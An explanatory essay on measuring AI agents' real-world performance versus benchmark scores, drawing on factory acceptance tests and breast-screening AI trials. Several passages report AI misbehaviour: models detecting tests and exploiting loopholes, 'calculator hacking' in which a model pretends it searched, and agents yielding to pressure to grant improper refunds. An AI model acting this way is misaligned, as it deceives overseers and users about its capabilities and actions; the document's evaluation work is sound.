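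The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so the increase could reflect better agents, better choices or both. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, and researchers raised the share of monitoring tasks from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

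The opposite can happen when people respond to better agents by giving them harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Here is how that could hide an improvement:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
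| Success on short tasks | 50% | 70% |
| Success on long tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are long | 20% | 80% |
| Overall success | 44% | 46% |

The agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but the overall figure has barely changed. OpenAI's separate figures for each length of task reduce this problem, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

Leaving out unclear results can also distort a success rate. The success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to The Rundown AI. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 25 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

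Completing a task unaided is also not the same as being useful. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. But an agent that needs one correction halfway through a six-hour task may still save most of those six hours. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help, so a count of unaided successes would leave them out.

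Figures from different developers can't be compared directly either. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people had already decided to delegate. Both companies sell the agents they describe, so outside researchers should check the figures before buyers rely on them.

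### The "evaluation gap"

Governments are also concerned about the mismatch between test results and real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls it an "evaluation gap". According to the report, tests before release are less reliable because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test.

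A loophole usually makes an agent look more capable than it is, because the agent can score without doing the job. A model that detects a test can make the result too high, by following rules more carefully than it would in real use, or too low, by not showing a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues are particularly worried that developers could release a model without discovering what it can do.

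They also describe AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems can answer expert questions in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors during long tasks. An employer who hires somebody with a mathematics degree can safely assume that the person can count, but an AI agent's success on a hard task is much weaker evidence that it will succeed on an easy one.

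These are good reasons to expect a gap, but a buyer can't tell from them how large it is. The gap may also be getting harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Good rankings, bad scores

A benchmark can rank agents correctly even when its scores don't match their success rates in deployment. If three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% on a benchmark but 45%, 40% and 35% at a company, the ranking is right but each benchmark score is twice the deployed one. This doesn't matter if the company has already decided to buy an agent and only wants the best one, but the error could be expensive if an agent has to succeed at least half the time to pay for itself.

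The Center for AI Safety saw something similar when it tried to replace the human evaluators of the freelance projects with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its scores for four earlier models matched the human ones on average, then applied it to two newer models:

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

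The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order), but it overstated the new models' scores by a factor of two to three. One reason is that newer models' bad work looks more convincing. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still weak at using the software needed for that.

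*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) predicted agents' full scores on eight benchmarks from their results on only some of the tasks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents that ran on unfamiliar scaffolds.

The scores were harder to predict than the rankings. Ndzomga measured this with R², which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 under the easiest conditions, 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 when he split the agents at random. On one benchmark of web tasks, R² was below zero even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

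Ndzomga predicted results on the same benchmark, not at a workplace, so this is only indirect evidence about deployment. His agents were also easier to rank than the ones a buyer compares. The largest of his benchmarks had 101 agents, and the best of 101 are fairly easy to tell from the worst. Buyers mostly choose among the top few, whose scores are close together. Even if 90% of all pairs are in the right order, as in Ndzomga's hardest test, many of the mistakes are probably among pairs with close scores.

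Rankings also change with the type of work. On the Scale Labs site, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads the finance and legal benchmarks but is not in the top three on any coding benchmark, so a law firm that chose its agent from a coding leaderboard would probably pick the wrong one. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 at writing software tests (67% to 62%) and lower at answering questions about code (60% to 63%), but those differences are within the margins of error.

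### When a test makes an agent look worse

Most of the errors so far have overstated what agents can do, but a test can also understate it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves an agent can do it, while an agent that fails may have lacked time, money or a suitable tool. A score is therefore a lower limit on ability under those conditions.

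The early freelance evaluations had all three problems. Brand and Burnham note that, besides having a one-hour limit, the agents worked on Linux computers, which don't run Photoshop or some other programs that professionals use. In another version of the test, an agent that needed a video was strongly encouraged to use a particular video generator, which was bad at drawing text. But these faults probably don't explain most of the low scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators extended the time limit and installed more software.

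Small changes in setup can greatly affect scores on other tests too. OpenAI reported that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with no change to the model itself. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so that it could continue working.

Larger budgets are another reason to expect better results in real use. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000. The freelance benchmark allowed most agents $50 for a project that took a professional a day and a half. Few companies would spend $2,400 on a $200 design job, but some would spend far more than $50 on an important piece of software.

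The standard can also be too strict. An agent fails a freelance project if its work is worse than the work of the professional the client originally paid, but a second professional might also fail that test. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human code they reviewed. If human freelancers met the freelance standard 70% of the time, the best agent's 21% success rate would be about 30% of the human rate.

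Faulty graders can also reject good work, as when SWE-Bench Pro tests required details missing from the instructions. These errors are probably most common when a benchmark is new, since developers have strong reasons to report tests that unfairly lower their agents' scores. They have little reason to report tests that inflate those scores, so an old benchmark is more likely to overstate an agent's ability, especially once its tasks have leaked into training data.

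### How agents differ from machines

The factory formula assumes that a buyer installs a particular machine, uses it for years and gives it a known job, but none of these assumptions is quite true of an AI agent.

Developers replace agents within months. The best score on the freelance projects rose about eightfold in a year, while Saginaw's robots would not have improved that much in the year after GM bought them. A company disappointed with its agent can often get a better one by changing a setting, which usually narrows the gap between what it was originally promised and what it eventually gets.

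The rapid replacement of AI models also makes the gap between benchmark and deployed results harder to measure. A hospital can use a three-year-old study of a sepsis model if it still runs the same version, but a study of AI agents that old mostly covers agents that have since been replaced. A company that uses agents may also have to repeat its own tests and retrain its staff with every new model, so some of the losses that a factory suffers once, after installation, can recur.

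Developers can also copy an agent easily. Two robots of the same type may differ slightly, and both wear out, but every copy of a model starts out identical. A company can therefore test the exact model it will use on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a baggage system. Such testing should narrow the gap for companies that do it. They still need to run each case more than once, because Rabanser and colleagues found that identical copies can give different answers to the same task.

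However, copies of an agent share its faults. A backup baggage system helps an airport because it seldom fails at the same time as the main one, but if an agent can't read a certain kind of invoice, every copy will fail on it. People also have to check more work as the number of agents grows. OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and no researcher can carefully review that much work in a day. If the company responds by checking less, the gap between benchmark and deployed results widens.

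The third difference, that people use agents for work nobody specified, usually widens the gap most. A vendor can rate a welding cell because it knows the cell will weld doors, but customers may use an agent sold for writing software to compare contracts. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use was growing fastest outside its original audience of software developers. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. A coding score is almost no help in judging the quality of that legal work.

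An agent's limits are also harder to state than a gripper's, which can be given in millimetres. Researchers often describe a coding agent's limit by the length of the tasks it can complete, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time increased. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

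Users can recover some of the loss by learning which jobs an agent does well and doing the rest themselves. But the work keeps changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients on the platform were asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for projects related to AI. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index date from 2025 or earlier, so even a perfect measure of how well agents do them would gradually become a worse forecast of how well agents do the jobs clients want done.

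## Tests that would predict delivered performance better

To find out how well an agent will do a company's work, the company has to test it on that work. Suitable methods already exist. Factories write tests into their purchase contracts, and hospitals try out software on data from past and current patients before any doctor acts on its output. Both run several tests in a row, because longer or more realistic tests reveal problems that a cheap early test misses.

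### Three tests in a factory contract

An acceptance test is a test that the purchase contract requires a system to pass before the buyer accepts it. The buyer usually withholds part of the price until then, which gives the vendor a reason to stay and fix faults.

In a factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers watch the machine run in the vendor's or integrator's workshop and compare it with the specification. They can catch missing functions and plainly broken software there, while the machine's builders are present, but not problems that come from the buyer's own parts, network or building. The warehouse prototype that impressed Denver's chief engineer had the same weakness.

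After installation, the engineers repeat the checks in a site acceptance test, which shows whether the machine works with the equipment around it. But the test often lasts only a day or two, with the vendor's staff present, so it provides little evidence about rare faults or how long the buyer's technicians will take to repair them.

In a guaranteed performance run, the machine has to maintain an agreed output for days or weeks with the buyer's operators running it, and the vendor pays a penalty if it falls short. A longer run is much more likely to reveal breakdowns. A machine that breaks down once every 100 hours on average has a 79% chance of getting through a 24-hour run without a breakdown, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300 hours.

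The contract also has to specify which parts count. If the vendor is allowed to exclude castings that the gripper can't hold, the automated cell in the earlier example will make 46 good parts an hour during the performance run and 39 afterwards. Even a fair run doesn't show what the factory would have achieved without the machine.

### How older software did well in the wrong test

Computer-aided detection in breast screening shows what can happen when buyers rely on an early test. The software marks possible cancers on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for a radiologist to check. American regulators approved it in 1998. Much of the early evidence came from laboratory studies of selected mammograms, including reader studies, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software.

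In one such study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a clear screening result. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. They also wanted to recall 23.9% of the healthy women for further tests when they used the software, compared with 16.9% when they didn't.

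That looks like a reasonable exchange until one applies the same rates to ordinary screening, where perhaps five women in 1,000 have cancer:

| | Reader study | Ordinary screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 120 | 1,000 |
| Women with cancer | 31 | 5 |
| Extra cancers found with the software | 3 | 0.5 |
| Extra healthy women recalled | 6 | 69 |
| Extra false recalls per extra cancer | 2 | about 140 |

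Data from practice later gave a ratio similar to the table's. Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which introduced the software during the study. Those seven detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that 32% more women were recalled and 20% more had a biopsy. The researchers estimated 156 false recalls for every additional woman diagnosed. The close match is partly luck, because the reader study used only cancers that screening had originally missed.

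By then the software was spreading quickly, because Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and the rate of false alarms was practically the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it didn't explain the result. The country was spending more than $400 million a year on the software.

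The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software had a detection rate of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this result comes from a subgroup. One possible explanation is that radiologists pay less attention to areas the software has not marked.

Reader studies also change how radiologists behave. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from ordinary screening in Sweden, half of them from women with cancer, and had radiologists read them again:

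| Same 758 mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists in the study probably realised that many of the women had cancer and became more suspicious. The AI then made them less suspicious, because its developers had set it up for ordinary screening. A hospital that looked only at the last two rows would conclude that AI makes radiologists miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. In ordinary screening, where radiologists are already less suspicious, the AI might have neither effect.

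Newer programs also compare better with radiologists in reader studies than in ordinary screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, reports a pooled AUC of 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists in reader studies. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions in ordinary screening, the two performed about equally well.

The older software was useful in some settings. In Britain two people normally read each mammogram, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of whether the software could replace one of them. Of 227 cancers, two readers found 199 and one reader with the software found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. American centres mostly added the software to a single reader's work, whereas the British trial used it to save the second reader's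 time. A test should therefore use the system as the buyer intends to use it.

### Past patients, then current ones

External validation avoids some of the problems of reader studies by using an ordinary series of cases from sites the developer didn't choose. It can still mislead if the cases are old. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. Many of the researchers worked for Google, so the test was less independent than Michigan's study of the sepsis model. The AI identified 54.1% of cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared nearly as many healthy women.

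The researchers then ran a silent trial at 12 London sites, where the AI read 9,266 new cases and nobody acted on its results. After about two weeks, they found that the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.98, but its recall threshold was too lenient. The team had set it using images from about 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. A stricter threshold lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

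In the earlier data, the AI had already recalled more of the women scanned on one manufacturer's newer machines (10.9%) than on the older ones (6.3%), but few women had been scanned on the newer machines. The silent trial also showed that the national screening software couldn't record the AI's results automatically.

A silent trial can uncover much larger losses. In *The silent trial*, a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants had an AUC of 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

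A silent trial can't show whether people will understand the output, ignore it or trust it too much, because nobody sees it during the trial. Hospitals also have no agreed way to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods varied and formal guidance was missing.

### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial includes people's reactions to the system and shows what would have happened without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas.

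Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI caused no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The researchers decided in advance that the AI would pass only if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

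The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, finding those extra cancers would have raised the detection rate to about 78%, compared with the reported 80.5%. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that would never have caused harm, and these results don't include deaths. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in the earliest kind, which is the most likely to be harmless.

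*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. If the AI had been missing cancers, the researchers could have stopped the study early.

### The same tests for an AI agent

A company can adapt all seven stages to agents, but in a slightly different order, because it can try an agent on old cases before connecting it to anything.

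| Stage | Procedure for an agent | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory acceptance test | Watch it do sample tasks in the vendor's set-up | The company's own files and systems |
| External validation | Run it on closed cases from the company's records | Changes since those cases |
| Site acceptance test | Connect it to copies of the company's systems and try every tool | Rare faults |
| Silent trial | Let it draft answers to new cases, but send none | How staff and customers react |
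| Randomised or staged rollout | Give it a random half of new cases, or one team at a time | Slow harms and later changes |
| Guaranteed performance run | Pay the vendor in full only if accepted results reach an agreed level for several weeks | What staff would have achieved without it |
| Monitoring | Check a random sample of finished work every week | Errors that reviewers can't see |

The closed cases should be a random sample of everything that came in, including cases that staff passed to a manager or gave up on. Many companies will be tempted to use only cases marked as resolved, but the example with 5% and 30% exceptions showed that leaving out the others can make a test badly wrong. If exceptions are rare, the company can include extra ones and then weight the results by how common each kind of case really is.

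The company should run each case several times. Before an agent gets access to the company's live systems, it can work on copies of them, where a wrong refund does no damage.

Tests should also include the people who will use the agent, since simulated users can be a poor substitute, as they were in the Oxford study of medical chatbots. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment with simulated shop customers in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

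Reviewers should decide whether they would accept the work without knowing whether an agent or a colleague did it, and record the time they spend. The company can then calculate the cost per accepted result. It should also test its scoring method by submitting an empty answer, because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks that Caban mentions.

### A benchmark from seven companies

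Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *AlphaEval*. They worked with seven companies for about a month each to turn real requirements into 94 tasks, such as choosing components for an order or writing an investment report. They deliberately kept the instructions as vague as the originals. Experts from the companies helped decide what counted as good work, and the team revised each company's tasks three or four times.

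In one task, an agent chose six candidates from 24 CVs, and the researchers compared its choices with the company's actual interview decisions. No agent scored above 39 out of 100 in this field. If the company also interviewed six people, random choices would score 25 on average. Another recruiter might also have disagreed with the company's choices, and the study has no human score for comparison.

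Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the best overall score, 64.4. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which supports testing the whole product rather than the model alone. These models are now out of date, so the difference between products is more useful to a buyer than the scores.

Lu and colleagues ran their best combination three times and reported a margin of error of 1.8 points. That figure is one standard deviation, and with only three runs a 95% margin would be about 4.5 points. With the wider margin, there is still a clear gap between Claude Code and Codex, but not between Claude Code and the third-placed product, which scored 61.3. Claude Opus 4.6 itself also graded many of the tasks. Human experts agreed with 85% to 90% of its judgements in a sample, but a buyer would do better to use a different model as judge.

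The benchmark also reveals failures that a simple task would hide. When an order's requirements contradicted each other, most agents invented a solution instead of reporting that none existed. But the researchers didn't track how the agents performed in use at the seven companies, so nobody knows yet whether the scores predict delivered performance better than other benchmarks do.

### Reading what the agent did

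Somebody has to read an agent's log to learn why it passed or failed a test, because the score doesn't show this. The log records the instructions the agent received, the steps it took and the results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They used language models to search the logs for suspicious failures and checked each task by hand.

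The researchers found faults in 25 of the tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the agents' average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that their average chance of doing so on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%. The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they may have missed faults that made other tasks too easy. The true effect on the score could therefore be smaller.

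In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. The logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, even though the two had similar scores. Real customers may press harder and more often, so an airline would want to know this before choosing between them.

### How many tasks a test needs

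Suppose a company wants to be confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 independent trials would be:

0.99^300 = 0.049

A system that fails 1% of the time has a just under 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A run of 30 trials without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

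If the company allows some failures, it needs a larger test to support the same claim:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then adds trials until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but if an agent's failures depend mainly on the task, those results provide little more information than 30 trials. Testers need different tasks to estimate how often the agent will fail on new work, though repeated runs do measure its consistency.

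A strict test will also reject some good agents. An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases meets the company's standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. An agent that fails in 0.1% of cases has a 74% chance.

The pass mark for ordinary quality should be somewhat above the level the company needs. Suppose an agent saves money only if staff accept at least 70% of its work, and the test has 200 tasks. If the pass mark is 152 accepted results, or 76%, an agent whose true rate is exactly 70% would pass about 4% of the time, and one at 80% would pass about 93% of the time. But if the company tests ten agents that are all at 70%, the chance that at least one passes is roughly one in three, which is another reason to test the winner again on new tasks.

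Monitoring also needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose staff normally accept 90% of an agent's work, and the company checks 50 random results a week and investigates whenever ten or more are unacceptable. The company will get a false alarm about once every 40 weeks. If acceptance falls to 80%, it has a 56% chance of noticing the drop in the first week and a 91% chance within three weeks.

### Testing the test

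A company can also find out how good its own test is, by writing down a forecast before the agent goes into use and scoring it afterwards. One common method is the Brier score. For each task, it takes the forecast chance of success, subtracts 1 if the agent succeeded or 0 if it failed, and squares the result. Lower is better. If every task gets the same forecast f and the agent really succeeds at a rate p, the average is:

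average score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecast can avoid it. The second part is the test's own error. Suppose staff end up accepting 60% of an agent's work:

| Source of the forecast | Forecast | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmark | 90% | 0.33 |
| Company's own test | 70% | 0.25 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rate | 60% | 0.24 |

A company can't judge a test by one agent, since even a bad test can be right once. But if it changes its agent every three months, after two years it will have eight forecasts to compare with eight results. The test isn't worth much if its forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each new agent would do as well as the last one.

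OpenAI's researchers made this comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and used those rates as forecasts for real use. For GPT-5.4, they improved the method after the model's release but finalised their forecasts before looking at the results.

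The replay beat the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast for eight of them. Across several models, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This error would barely affect the Brier score because both rates are close to zero, so the ratio of the two rates is a better measure for rare failures. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce.

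Replays are also harder to distinguish from real use than ordinary tests are. A language model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. This should make it harder for a model to behave better under test than it does in use.

OpenAI also tried replaying the work of agents that use tools. For about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it had a second model imitate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and records of past responses. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the imitations and was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed. When the second model lacked those aids, its imitations fooled the third model only 11.6%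 of the time.

A company could use the same method to forecast useful work. It could run a new agent on last month's requests, forecast how many of its results the staff will accept, and check the forecast a month later.

### Cost, privacy and short-lived models

The most common objection is cost. In the earlier example of an agent that answers billing complaints, a 300-case test would cost about $600 for the AI and $1,200 for 30 hours of checking. That is about 1% of the $160,000 the company expects to spend on those replies each year. But if each result took two hours to check, checking would take 600 hours, and a small company might reasonably settle for fewer cases and a less certain answer.

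Randomised trials cost more, and *AI as an intervention* recommends first getting as much as possible from past data and silent trials. Skipping the randomised trial can also be expensive, as American spending on computer-aided detection showed. Reading logs costs money too, though Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few closely is worth more than doing extra runs.

Privacy is a harder problem for some buyers. The records that make the best test contain customers' names, health details or trade secrets, which a company like AKE can't send to an outside developer. It can run the test on its own servers, which may rule out the strongest models, or remove the sensitive details, which may also remove what made a case difficult. Public data are a possible substitute, but when OpenAI's researchers replayed old public conversations, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average,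 compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

Developers may also replace a model before a trial ends. MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* quotes a Harvard radiologist who raised this objection in 2007, warning that large trials of computer-aided detection software would be "expensive, controversial, indeterminate, or quickly passé". The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and no company will wait that long to choose an agent.

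Most office work gives results much faster than cancer screening does. To detect a rise in accepted replies from 70% to 75%, a company needs about 1,250 cases in each half of a randomised rollout, which takes five days if it handles 500 cases a day. The trial can be this short because success is common and staff can judge it at once. Finding out whether an agent causes one more lawsuit a year would take far longer. Assigning cases at random also avoids some of the trouble METR had with developers who refused to work without AI, because employees don't choose which cases the agent gets.

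When a new model arrives, the company can reuse the procedure, the reviewers' instructions and the pass mark, and needs only new test cases. It should ask the vendor to announce model changes in advance, because otherwise it may not learn of one until its monitoring figures get worse.

The last objection is that a test becomes less useful once people work to pass it. The buyer can make it harder for the vendor to tune an agent to the test by keeping the cases secret, drawing new ones from recent records each time, and telling the vendor only what kinds of mistakes the agent made.

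Keeping a test secret doesn't help if its measure is flawed. A vendor paid for each accepted result has a reason to make its agent's work look convincing, and a busy reviewer may accept a polished reply with the wrong amount in it. The company should check some accepted work again later, when it knows whether the customer complained or the payment failed. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues also demanded better work as agents improved, so a 70% acceptance rate may reflect better work one year than it did the year before. Mixing a few old results into each new batch, without telling reviewers which ones are old, would show how much stricter the reviewers had become.
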